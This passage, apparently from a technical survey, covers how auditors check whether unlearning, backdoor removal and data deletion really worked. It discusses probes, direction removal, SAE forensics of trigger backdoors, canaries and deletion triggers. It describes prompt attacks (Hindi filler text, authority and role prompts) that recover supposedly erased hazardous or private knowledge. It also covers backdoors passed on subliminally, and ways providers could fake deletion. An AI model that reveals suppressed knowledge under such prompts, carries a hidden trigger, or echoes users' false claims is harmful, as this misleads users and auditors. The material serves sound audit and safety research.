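|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The fourth and fifth columns each sum to zero, and so does p − y. The loss has only one lowest point, so the best logistic probe has zero weights and predicts 50% for every input. Yet the product in the last column matches the property perfectly. The model could use this information too, because the size of x₁ + x₂ is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, and two neurons in the next layer are enough to compute it.

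A failed probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum couldn't recover the property at that layer and word, on those prompts. The information may still be in a nonlinear combination of coordinates, at another layer, or in weights that the model didn't use for those prompts.

A successful probe is stronger evidence. According to *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), it sets a lower bound on what the activations carry, as long as the auditor compares its accuracy with a suitable baseline. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four unlearning methods cut an image classifier's accuracy on one class of pictures to 0.02% or less, but linear probes still recognised the class 70% to 83% of the time. The activations clearly held information about the class that the outputs didn't show. It is harder to say how much of this was left-over knowledge, and the baseline matters because features learned from other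 pictures could also help a probe recognise a class the model had never trained on.

### Outputs, probabilities and probes on eight unlearning methods

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They recorded the letter each model wrote, the option it gave the highest probability, and what linear probes could read at each layer. They also reworded the questions as poems or conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, and put unrelated filler text before them.

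One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%. Putting Hindi filler text before each question raised it to 57.3%. No other rewording worked nearly as well, and none of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi worked. An auditor who had tried only English rewordings might well have passed the model.

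The filler also raised the accuracy of the probes and of the option probabilities. The probes read the activations that a particular prompt produced, and a different prompt made the knowledge readable, so the probes were not an independent check on what the weights contained.

RMU gave a more confusing result. Its overall score was also about 30%, but only 40% of its answers were a valid letter. About 40% of those were right, and Jang and colleagues counted every invalid answer as a 25% guess:

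0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.31.

A model can therefore score near chance overall but do better on the questions it does answer. This is only weak evidence that knowledge survives, because the valid answers may have come from easier questions, and always choosing the longest option would score even higher on the full test.

The probes found nothing useful in the RMU model, as Li and colleagues had reported when they introduced the method. Jang and colleagues count RMU among the methods with robust removal, but retraining experiments and experiments that change no weights both contradict that.

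### Removing one direction from the activations

If RMU hides knowledge by pushing activations in one direction, removing that direction should bring some of it back. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, applied this to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They computed u from the average difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's on hazardous text. Removing u mostly restored coherent writing and recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP biology and 45% of the accuracy lost on cybersecurity. They concluded that RMU mainly adds "junk" to the activations, while some deeper change keeps the rest of the knowledge inaccessible.

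This explains how the probes could fail on a model that still had much of the knowledge. If the junk prevents later layers from looking up the answer, the answer never appears in the activations, so no probe of any kind could read it. In that case, the failure has a different cause from the one in the two-coordinate example.

An independent replication extended the test to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on WMDP biology before unlearning. Removing a direction raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and a variant of RMU recovered a similar share of its lost accuracy. The NPO model's score rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model wrote incoherent text for any input, so the higher score may not reflect usable knowledge. A model trained to answer "I don't know" improved only from 34.9% to 42.1%. The gradient difference model and a variant of NPO showed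 no confirmed recovery. General scores stayed flat, and removing random directions or a matched control direction produced no significant recovery.

Even for RMU, the rise overstates what a user would get. The experimenter read a sample of explanations for answers that changed after the removal, and only 40% supported the right answer. Many of the others contradicted it.

The replication also tested whether the models were just refusing to answer. Refusal often depends on a single direction as well, but the experimenter found a clean one only in the RMU variant. Removing it cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero and left its biology score unchanged. An auditor who tried only this direction would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but removing a different direction recovered 61% of the loss.

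Random directions are a natural placebo because they rarely line up with anything meaningful. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove that in d dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a given one stays within ±ε with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

With d = 4,096, as in these models, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 is less than three in a billion.

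This also makes the placebo rather weak. A random direction accounts, on average, for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little, whereas RMU has pushed the activations far along its own direction. The matched control is more convincing because it is more like the direction being tested.

Dropping a random direction isn't always harmless. Dang and colleagues trained models to drop a chosen direction on hazardous text. In one experiment, Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 50.2% when the direction was random, and to 32.9% when it was related to truthfulness. In another experiment, on sentiment, dropping a random direction lowered the score to 37.7%, almost as much as dropping the sentiment-related one, which lowered it to 35.4%.

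A cruder way to bypass the disruption is to insert activations from the original model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) does this at layer 6 of an RMU model, then runs the later layers. Accuracy returns to the original level even though two of those later layers were changed by RMU, so they evidently don't block the knowledge once it reaches them. But the knowledge may have come from the original model's activations, so the result doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept it.

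### Testing the checks on models with known contents

All these disagreements raise the same problem, which is that nobody knows what the unlearned models really contain. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore tested the checks on models whose contents were known in advance. GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B learned the birth cities of invented people, each chosen from 12 cities. Kaleem then compared two kinds of model that rarely gave the right city for 48 of these people:

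- Models that had never learned those 48 cities, trained from the same starting point on everything else.
- Models that had learned them and then unlearned them with the lower layers frozen, so that the activations there stayed identical to those of a model that could still answer.

Kaleem scored each check by the chance that a randomly chosen person gets a higher reading in the tested model than in a never-taught one. A score of 0.5 means the check can't distinguish the two models, and a score near 0 or 1 means it separates them well.

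Ordinary questions failed, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 even when Kaleem paraphrased them. Linear probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89. The logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into word probabilities, scored 0.88 or higher. The gain from relearning, measured on people left out of the retraining, scored 0.65 to 0.80.

Having passed this test, the internal checks contradicted each other on ordinary unlearning methods. The scores on Qwen3 were:

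| Check | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

The RMU model looks exactly like one that never learned the cities on the probe, but clearly differs from it on the other two checks. The case against NPO is weaker because its relearning score is only a little above 0.5. Kaleem also measured relearning on just one never-taught model, so it is unclear how much that score varies by chance.

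The probe worked on the frozen models because their lower layers still produce readable traces of the right city, and only the upper layers suppress them. That success didn't extend to RMU, which disrupts the activations in earlier layers. A check validated on one way of hiding knowledge can miss knowledge hidden in another, so auditors need test models that cover several ways.

The simplest check worked best. Kaleem compared the probability each model gave the right city with the probability from a never-taught model, and every unlearned model gave it far less. For RMU, the average log-probability was 7.8 lower, which makes the right city about 2,400 times less probable. Little of this was general damage, since the same measure hardly changed for people no model had learned about. A model that never learned where someone was born has no basis for giving the right city an especially low probability.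 If the right city has fallen further than the other eleven, the model still distinguishes it from them, so it still holds the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

This check can be run without access to the weights, but it needs a comparison model that was never taught the facts. Kaleem could train one because the models were small and the facts were invented.

Kaleem also tested a rule based on how far activations move, which is a poor guide to what information they have lost. The rule treats a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations on those facts moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations on people the model had never learned about. It rejected LEACE, a method that provably erases all linear information, at every layer of GPT-2. On Qwen3, it accepted one of the models with frozen lower layers, where the facts were still present.

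### Adversarial prompts without a never-taught baseline

A never-taught model would also help in judging prompt attacks. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026) unlearned two of the invented TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B and had another language model write and refine prompts to extract the facts. Some prompts claimed authority, some set up a role, and others asked the model to complete an encyclopedia entry. A third model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes.

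| Method | Forget Quality, ordinary questions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Forget Quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the questions it was meant to forget resembles that of a model trained without them, and the best score is 1. A model unlearned with SimNPO looks almost perfect on ordinary questions, but it appears to reveal nearly as much under attack as a model that never unlearned anything.

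In Gupta and colleagues' showcase example, a prompt that called the question important for academic research made the SimNPO model state that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never heard of him might guess the same from his name, and might also guess his gender, which another question asks for. Without an attack success rate for a model that was never taught these facts, we cannot tell how much of the 74.7% success rate is recovered knowledge.

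The judge makes mistakes too. It gave a score of 0.739 to an answer that described the author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer in the training data. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on seven of ten responses. In two of the three errors, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. But several responses in that small sample reproduced long, specific sentences from the forgotten data almost word for word, which guessing can't explain. The attacks did recover knowledge, though probably less than the headline rates imply.

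Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, at 2.95% of responses. The rate was exactly zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but the measure was word overlap with a reference answer, which may have missed correct answers in another script.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests indirect questions that require combining several facts, such as asking about an author through the title of a book. For five unlearning methods, these questions recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than direct questions did on most of the models tested.

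Asking once can also understate how much the model still knows. In a separate test of LUNAR, a method that redirects activations towards "I don't know" answers, the model gave the supposedly forgotten answer about 5% of the time on a single try. With 16 tries per question, it gave at least one right answer for about 30% of the questions.

### Traits passed on through training data

An audit can also look for the wrong kind of trace. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up one of the teacher's traits even though the training data never states it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares two kinds of trait, a preference for a particular word and a tendency to agree with users' false claims.

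For the word preference, the teacher favoured a word such as "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's word probabilities on random text, with "seven" masked out of the training. Its probability of producing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5. This happened because the teacher also favoured words with similar output vectors, such as "eight" and "nine", and learning to favour those words made the student more likely to produce "seven" too. When Madl also masked 5, 20 or 100 of these neighbours, the probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 respectively. Masking the same numbers of random words left it at 0.49.

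Madl measured the tendency to agree by how much more the student came to agree with false claims than with true ones, so a general habit of saying yes wouldn't count. With words of agreement and correction masked, the student acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect. Masking their neighbours as well reduced this only to 0.59.

The first pair of figures measures a probability and the second a share of the teacher's effect, and the two pairs come from different models. In proportion, masking removed about 94% of the word preference and 6% of the tendency to agree. Further experiments suggest that this difference arises because the internal layers carry the tendency to agree. It survived in full when Madl combined a trained student's internal layers with the original model's output layer, but was almost absent in the reverse combination. If an auditor used a planted word preference to check whether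 masking had cleaned the training data, the marker could nearly vanish while a behaviour carried by the internal layers still passed to the student almost intact.

Scanning the finished students gave similarly mixed results. Madl looked for the words whose probability had risen most compared with students trained without any trait. The planted word was among the top five in all 32 students from each of two model families, and adjusting its output vector removed the preference. The scan also flagged the students that agreed with false claims, but adjusting the flagged words didn't change their behaviour.

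Madl then passed on a backdoor that made the student comply with restricted but harmless requests when given a secret trigger. To look for the backdoor without knowing the trigger, Madl optimised an artificial prompt to produce compliance. Early in the optimisation, the backdoored Gemma model complied at a rate of 0.31, against an average of 0.78 for clean models, so it looked safer than they did on this test. The backdoored Qwen model fell within the normal range. Madl tried only this way of searching for the trigger, and others might have done better.

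### Features that recognise a trigger and features that carry it out

A check inside the model can find a real sign of a backdoor that plays little part in making the backdoor work. Huang and colleagues' agents could recognise a trigger without acting on it, and a model can similarly use different internal features for recognising and acting. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon's two pretraining backdoors, which make the models continue English text in French or German.

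They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j d_j.

Each d_j is the direction of one feature, and h_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. To test what the features did, they set h_j to zero on triggered prompts or added d_j on prompts without a trigger.

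At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Only the residual-stream features had much control over the behaviour:

| French trigger, layer 15 | Best F1 | French after removing features | French after adding a feature, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
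| One attention run | 1.0 | No drop | 1% |
| Strongest residual-stream run | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |

The attention feature would be an excellent detector of triggered prompts. But if an auditor removed the feature and the detector stopped firing, the result would be a false negative, because the model would still switch to French.

Removing features and adding them also gave different results. With autoencoders trained on text containing extra triggers, removing residual-stream features at layer 15 cut the German response from 92% to zero, but adding a single German feature at that layer hardly ever produced German without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw little German in training, but that can't be the whole reason, because one German feature at the same layer produced German 93% of the time with an autoencoder trained on text without triggers.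 In the last layer, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words, and after the selected features were removed, the trigger still produced French 77% of the time, compared with 71% before. The features in that layer only reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

Earlier work on Gaperon also found a trigger signal that ordinary probes for language miss. In the middle layers, the signal lies in directions separate from those that normally indicate a text's language. An auditor probing those layers for French might find no sign of it even when the model is about to write in French.

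An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have a harder task. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without any triggers, the best feature removals at layer 26 reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. They still used triggered prompts to choose the features, which an auditor couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

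## Canaries and deletion triggers planted in training data

Auditors plant canaries in training data, such as made-up customer records that each contain a random code, to measure how well a model memorises its data. Someone who gives a company personal data can hide a private trigger in it, then use the trigger to check whether the company deleted the data on request. Canaries and triggers are both markers for ordinary records, which are much harder to test.

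### Checking a deletion with a private trigger

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a customer who can only query a model can't see what the company trained it on. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test for such customers. Each customer randomly picks a pattern of four pixels (or four words, for text) and a target label. They add the pattern to some of their samples and relabel those samples with the target, which plants a backdoor in any model trained on them.

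After requesting deletion, the customer puts the pattern on n new samples, sends them to the model and counts how often it gives the target label. The test compares two hypotheses:

- H₀: the company deleted the data, and each query gives the target label with probability q.
- H₁: the company kept the data, and each query gives the target label with probability p.

A model that hasn't learned the customer's pattern will still give the target label at some rate q, which is about one in ten for a model with ten labels. The customer can estimate q by trying a pattern the model has never seen. They can estimate p, the rate for a model that has learned their pattern, by trying that pattern soon after training. The test can't detect copies in storage, so "deleted" means only that the company left the data out of the model's training.

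The customer accuses the company if at least k of the n queries give the target label. This rule can go wrong in two ways, with probabilities

α = Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

β = Σ from i = 0 to k − 1 of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. α is the chance of accusing an honest company, and β is the chance of clearing one that kept the data, which is the false negative. With five queries, q = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the errors are:

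| Target labels needed for an accusation | Honest company accused (α) | Dishonest company cleared (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26.3% |

For a fixed number of queries, a stricter rule lowers one error rate but raises the other. Sending more queries can lower both. If the customer sends ten queries and requires five target labels, α is 0.16% and β is 0.64%. If the customer sends thirty and requires ten, α is 0.05% and β is less than one in a hundred million.

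In the main experiments by Sommer and colleagues, 5% of users took part, and each altered half of their samples. Across four image datasets and one news dataset, p was at least 94% and q was at most 26%. With thirty queries and α set at 0.1%, β never exceeded seven in a trillion.

Those figures use averages over users, and a few users did much worse. For some whose data had been left out of training, the pattern still worked most of the time, so they would have accused an honest company. Sommer and colleagues think someone else had picked a similar pattern and the same label. They suggest that users pool their results or plant several patterns each.

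### Passing the test without deleting the data

The tiny values of β apply when the company leaves the trigger alone. Sommer and colleagues also simulated a company that keeps the data and runs Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to give the right labels when they appear. On handwritten digits, this lowered p from 95.60% to 66.61% and raised β, but only to about five in 100,000, so the test still worked well.

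Neural Cleanse was the only defence they tried, and later defences are stronger. The purification methods that Zhu and colleagues compared left triggers with average success rates of 4% to 17%, roughly what a customer would expect from a ten-label model if their data had really been deleted. Those tests didn't involve dozens of users with private triggers, which may be harder to remove. Neural Cleanse worked less well as more users took part.

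Suppose that a defence lowers the trigger's success rate p from 0.8 to 0.2 after the customer has settled on a rule. A company that kept the data then passes 94% of the time under both the three-in-five rule and the ten-in-thirty rule. A suspicious customer could require fewer target labels before concluding that the company kept the data. But if p falls to 0.1, no number of queries can distinguish this company from an honest one, because the trigger no longer tracks whether the data was kept.

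Sommer and colleagues point out that customers would notice a fully effective defence before asking for deletion, because their trigger would never have worked. This check catches a company that always runs the defence, but not one that waits for a deletion request before acting. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a company could cheat by fine-tuning the model on the samples identified in the request, with their correct labels. The trigger then stops working, although the model has had extra training on the data it was supposed to lose.

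A trigger can also fade when the company is honest. If the company keeps training its model on other people's data, the new samples may overwrite the pattern, much as further training by pirates stopped planted backdoors from working. Sommer and colleagues therefore advise customers to estimate p and q shortly before they request deletion. A company that routinely screens its training data for oddities might also discard the altered samples and keep the rest of that customer's data. Testing for the trigger would then not show whether the company had deleted the samples the customer most wants removed.

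Zhang, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that model providers can get round current verification strategies while keeping the information they were supposed to remove. Xue and colleagues add that a provider could publish only the results that look good, since checks can disagree.

### Deleting some samples and checking another

The shortcut described by Xu and colleagues works because the customer tests the model on the same samples they want deleted. In the alternative Xu and colleagues propose, the customer picks a test image that the model should classify correctly, called the reaction sample, and slightly alters a small set of training images so that a model trained on them will misclassify it. The customer later asks the company to delete the altered images but checks only the reaction sample. If the company removes the altered images,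 the model should classify the reaction sample correctly again.

To find suitable alterations, the customer compares two gradients. Φ is the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the reaction sample, and Ψ is the average gradient from the altered images with their own labels. The customer adjusts the images to minimise

B = 1 − (Φ · Ψ) / (‖Φ‖ ‖Ψ‖).

When B is close to zero, the two gradients point the same way, so each training step that fits the altered images also pushes the model towards the mistake. The altered images keep their correct labels throughout, so fine-tuning on them with those labels gives the company no obvious way to cheat. The company also can't tell from the deletion request which image the customer will check.

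This is a better design, but the customer must know the model's architecture and have the computing power to optimise the images, or trust someone else to do it. The mathematical argument for it assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks. Ordinary further training might also correct the model's mistake on the reaction sample, so the marker can fade without any deletion. A mistake that persists after the deletion request is therefore fairly good evidence that the company did nothing, while its disappearance is weaker evidence of deletion.

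### Different scores for the same canary

Auditors can score a canary in several ways, and the scores can disagree about the same model. In June 2026, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, compared three. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, until it could recite 20 text canaries. They then trained it further on material that contained none of them. Each canary was a short answer with a random code inside it:

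| Part of the answer | Token positions | Within the first 20 tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | 0–9 | All ten |
| Fixed label before the code | 10 | Yes |
| Secret code | 11–23 | Only the first nine of 13 |
| Fixed ending | 24 | No |

One score was the average loss over the first 20 tokens, where a rise means that the model finds the text less probable. Another was the average loss on the 13 tokens of the code alone. The third was exact recall, the share of canaries the model reproduced in full when it always chose the most probable next token. In two cases, the scores gave conflicting results:

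| Further training on 5,000 examples of | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret code | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

In the screen task, the damage was concentrated in the last token of the code, at position 23. The 20-token average stops at position 19, so it stayed flat while the model began to get codes wrong. After the refusal training, nearly all of the rise in that average came from the fixed opening. Its ten tokens rose by an average of 0.0297, and 10 × 0.0297 / 20 gives 0.0149 of the total 0.0150. An auditor who treated the rise as forgetting would have been wrong, because the model could still recite every code.

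Exact recall can also understate what a model retains. The drop to 0.88 came from 7 failures in 60 attempts, involving three of the 20 canaries, and in those failures the model got only the last character or two wrong. When Fan and colleagues let it try up to 16 times with some randomness, it produced the right code in 58 of the 60 cases. The secret was still in the model, although the model's most probable answer had changed.

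The effect was more extreme in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. After training on the screen task, it recited only 37% of the canaries, but its loss on the secret codes had risen by just 0.0006. That loss is measured with the correct opening already in the context. The loss on the first 20 tokens had risen by 0.81, so the model had probably stopped producing the opening but retained the code. Anyone who supplied the opening might still be able to extract the code.

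These examples show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Fan and colleagues used 20 canaries per condition and three training runs, and chose the cases afterwards from 34 combinations of canary type and further training. The pattern in the table didn't recur on two smaller models, which showed other disagreements or almost no change. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the loss on the whole secret, a breakdown by part of the text, and exact recall over at least four attempts.

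### Training conditions that change a canary's score

Even a well-chosen score depends on how the canary appeared in training. In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, at OpenAI, measured this using exposure, a standard score for canaries. They ranked every candidate code by how probable the model found it. If the true code comes r-th out of N,

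exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

For four-digit codes, N is 10,000. A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29. We would expect a code the model had never seen to rank in the middle, which gives an exposure of 1.

The largest effect came from whether the training input contained the code. Each fine-tuning example had an input, such as a bank customer's query, and a target answer that contained the code. In one condition the input also contained the code, and in the other the code was blanked out of the input. With the code blanked out, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached the maximum median exposure after 16 appearances of each canary. With the code in the input, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied that one every time.

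An auditor could easily get a false negative if the canaries show their codes in the input but the real records contain private details only in the answers. The canaries may then score close to zero while the model memorises the real details. Canaries whose codes are blanked out in the input could overstate the risk for records whose private details appear in the input.

Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on each canary eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of the run. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 respectively, so late canaries had the highest exposure. With a learning rate that declined during training, the order reversed, at 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. If an auditor adds a canary near the end of such a run, it could score close to chance while earlier records remain memorised.

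Other canaries in the same run also changed the result. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries did, but reached the maximum of 13.29 in a run where others appeared more often. An auditor who adds canaries to measure more precisely may therefore change what they are measuring.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found similar effects in models that read text from screenshots. They don't claim that their exposure values carry over to real private records, and they warn that other prompts might extract a code that theirs did not. None of their experiments involved unlearning, but the results matter for unlearning audits because a weakly memorised canary can disappear long before a well-memorised record does.

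### Canaries that are meant to be weak

Canaries can also test adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to classify an image correctly after someone has made tiny, deliberate changes to it. The usual measure is an average over ordinary test images, which can hide the weakest cases. Jung and Szyller (November 2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for those cases by planting images they expected to be easy to disturb.

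They made canaries from training images that an earlier model could barely classify, replacing each label with the second most likely one. After training a classifier with a defence against tampering, they kept the canaries for which it had learned the wrong label. They then searched for a tiny change to each image that would bring back the original label. With adversarial training as the defence, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the test images the model had classified correctly, while the search restored the original label for 91.10% of the canaries. Canaries made up 1% of the training images, and accuracy under ordinary attack was no worse than without them.

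Part of this gap comes from comparing different tasks. Moving a mislabelled image back to its correct label should be easier than pushing a normal image towards a wrong one. With another defence, TRADES, the recovery rate was 64.29% for the chosen canaries and 52.27% for canaries with random images and labels, compared with about 39% for the ordinary attack. Mislabelling alone may therefore account for about half of the difference, although the model had learned the wrong label for fewer than a fifth of the random canaries.

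Jung and Szyller also tested defences that calculate a certified radius, the size up to which changes to an image are guaranteed not to alter its label. With randomised smoothing, the average radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. They found no successful attack inside a certified radius, but the guarantees covered much smaller changes to canaries than to regular images.

Errors from a canary of this kind are likely to be false alarms, because the auditor chose it to fail before ordinary images do. A deletion trigger that fades early produces a false negative instead.

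### Surface canaries and canaries tied to content

One way to keep a marker from disappearing before the property it tracks is to build it from something the system needs. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Owns This Agent?* for a different purpose, tracing a harmful AI agent to the account that runs it. They planted canaries in material the agent would read, such as web pages and messages, so that the company hosting its language model could search its logs for them. They didn't plant canaries in training data, but their distinction between markers built this way and other markers would apply there too.

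A surface canary is an exact string, such as an unusual reference code. It is easy to plant and find, but paraphrasing the text before it reaches the model can destroy the canary while preserving the meaning. A content-based canary is a combination of ordinary properties, such as a page's purpose and layout or a caller's mood and way of speaking. Chocron and colleagues planted five such properties at a time and counted a match when a classifier found at least three in a conversation, or at least four in a web page or hacking session.

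| Material | Matched without rewriting | After general paraphrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked material wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |

For the targeted rewriting, the adversary knew the full list of possible properties but not which five were in use. Web pages held up best, probably because they repeat the same information in headings, menus and text. The marked pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made matches easier to find.

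Removing the content-based canaries had harmful side effects. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine properties in a conversation, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, but still left 84.7% of conversations traceable. In hacking exercises with six planted properties, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. They didn't measure these effects at the settings in the table, so it is unclear how much the adversary would have lost by bringing the match rate for conversations down to 19.2%.

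## How to test whether a marker and its target are coupled

To rely on a marker, an auditor needs evidence that interventions which remove it usually remove the target too. The model under audit can't provide that evidence, because nobody can measure its target directly. It has to come from other models, where researchers have planted both the marker and the target and can measure each. A full test would go in this order:

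1. State the claim, including the class of interventions it covers and the share of missed targets that would be acceptable.
2. Build models in which researchers can measure both the marker and the target.
3. Match the two in age, amount of training data, training method and task.
4. Apply the intervention at several strengths, and plot what is left of the target against what is left of the marker.
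5. Remove the marker alone and measure the target, then remove the target alone and measure the marker.
6. Repeat the measurements on a set of controls.
7. Count how often the target outlasted the marker, and calculate the uncertainty in that count.

Published experiments cover most of these steps, but usually only a few at a time.

### The claim and the test models

A testable claim about a marker names the methods and limits it covers. "A low WMDP score means the hazardous knowledge is gone" is too broad to test, because RMU and data filtering can produce similar scores in models that relearn at very different speeds. A testable version is that if a developer applies RMU or one of its variants to a model of about eight billion parameters until it scores below 27% on WMDP biology, brief retraining will raise its score by at most five points more than it raises the score of a model that was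 never taught the material. Researchers should fix these numbers before they see any results, since otherwise they can choose limits that fit the results.

The target needs a measurement that isn't just the marker in another form. For a planted backdoor, researchers can measure how often a trigger that wasn't used in the removal still works, then retrain the model briefly to check whether a trigger that has stopped working is really gone. For knowledge, invented facts work best, because researchers can train a second model without them for comparison.

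The marker and the target are matched because any difference between them could explain why one outlasts the other. For instance, backdoors planted with LoRA are more fragile than those planted with full-weight training, and a canary that appears only a few times in training may fade before a record that appears often. Equal starting scores aren't enough, because the backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted one at a time all worked about 100% of the time at first, but planting a second backdoor erased many of them and left others working.

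A well-matched pair is also the most favourable case for the marker, because in a real audit the marker is often newer and simpler than the target. After the matched test, researchers should reintroduce one difference at a time, for example by planting the target early in training and the marker late. If the coupling weakens, the size of the drop suggests how far a late marker would mislead an auditor about an early target.

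### Plotting the target against the marker

If the marker and the target fade at constant rates a and b, the shares of them that are left, M and T, are related by

T = M^(b/a), or log T = (b/a) log M.

Plotting the fraction of the target that remains against the fraction of the marker that remains, on logarithmic axes, gives a straight line whose slope is the target's rate of fading divided by the marker's. A slope of 1 means that the two fade together. With a slope of 0.2, a model that has lost 90% of the marker still has 63% of the target. Researchers can estimate the slope from mild interventions, while both are easy to measure, and use it to predict how much of the target will be left once the marker is too faint to detect.

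The prediction fails if the points don't follow a line. The backdoors that Bouger and colleagues removed kept working for much of a run and then failed suddenly, which a line fitted to the early points would not predict. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths around the one at which the marker disappears, and some well beyond it.

A success rate is a poor measure in this range. The log-probability that the model assigns to the planted behaviour can still show differences after the success rate reaches zero. Measuring again after further training is also useful, since some backdoors in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* came back without anyone trying to restore them.

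### Removing one at a time

An intervention can make the marker and the target fade together just because it weakens everything the model learned recently. Trying to remove only the marker tests whether the two depend on the same parts of the model. If the target remains after the marker is gone, an auditor who relied on the marker would get a false negative. The opposite test is to try removing only the target, and if the marker remains after the target is gone, it will cause false alarms.

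Researchers need both tests because the effect can run mostly one way. When Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, some other backdoors weakened too, but removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the fixed-sentence ones. They removed each backdoor in turn and measured all the others, and this grid is a good template. Including several kinds of target also shows which kinds the marker misses.

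Removing only the marker also simulates a developer who trains directly against it. A marker could track its target well under ordinary safety training and still fail this test. An auditor should use such a marker only if the developer doesn't know what it is.

### Controls

Each control guards against a different misreading of the results:

| Control | What researchers do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
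| Clean training | Run the same number of steps on ordinary data, with no triggers or target material | Crediting the intervention with ordinary forgetting |
| Untargeted training | Train on something unrelated that changes the model's habits, such as talking like a pirate | Crediting a method with removing something that almost any training would remove |
| Decoy markers | Measure items that look like the marker but were never in the training data | Mistaking familiarity with the format for memory of the marker |
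| Random changes of equal size | Add noise to the weights, scaled to the size of the intervention's change | Mistaking the effect of any disturbance for an effect of this intervention |
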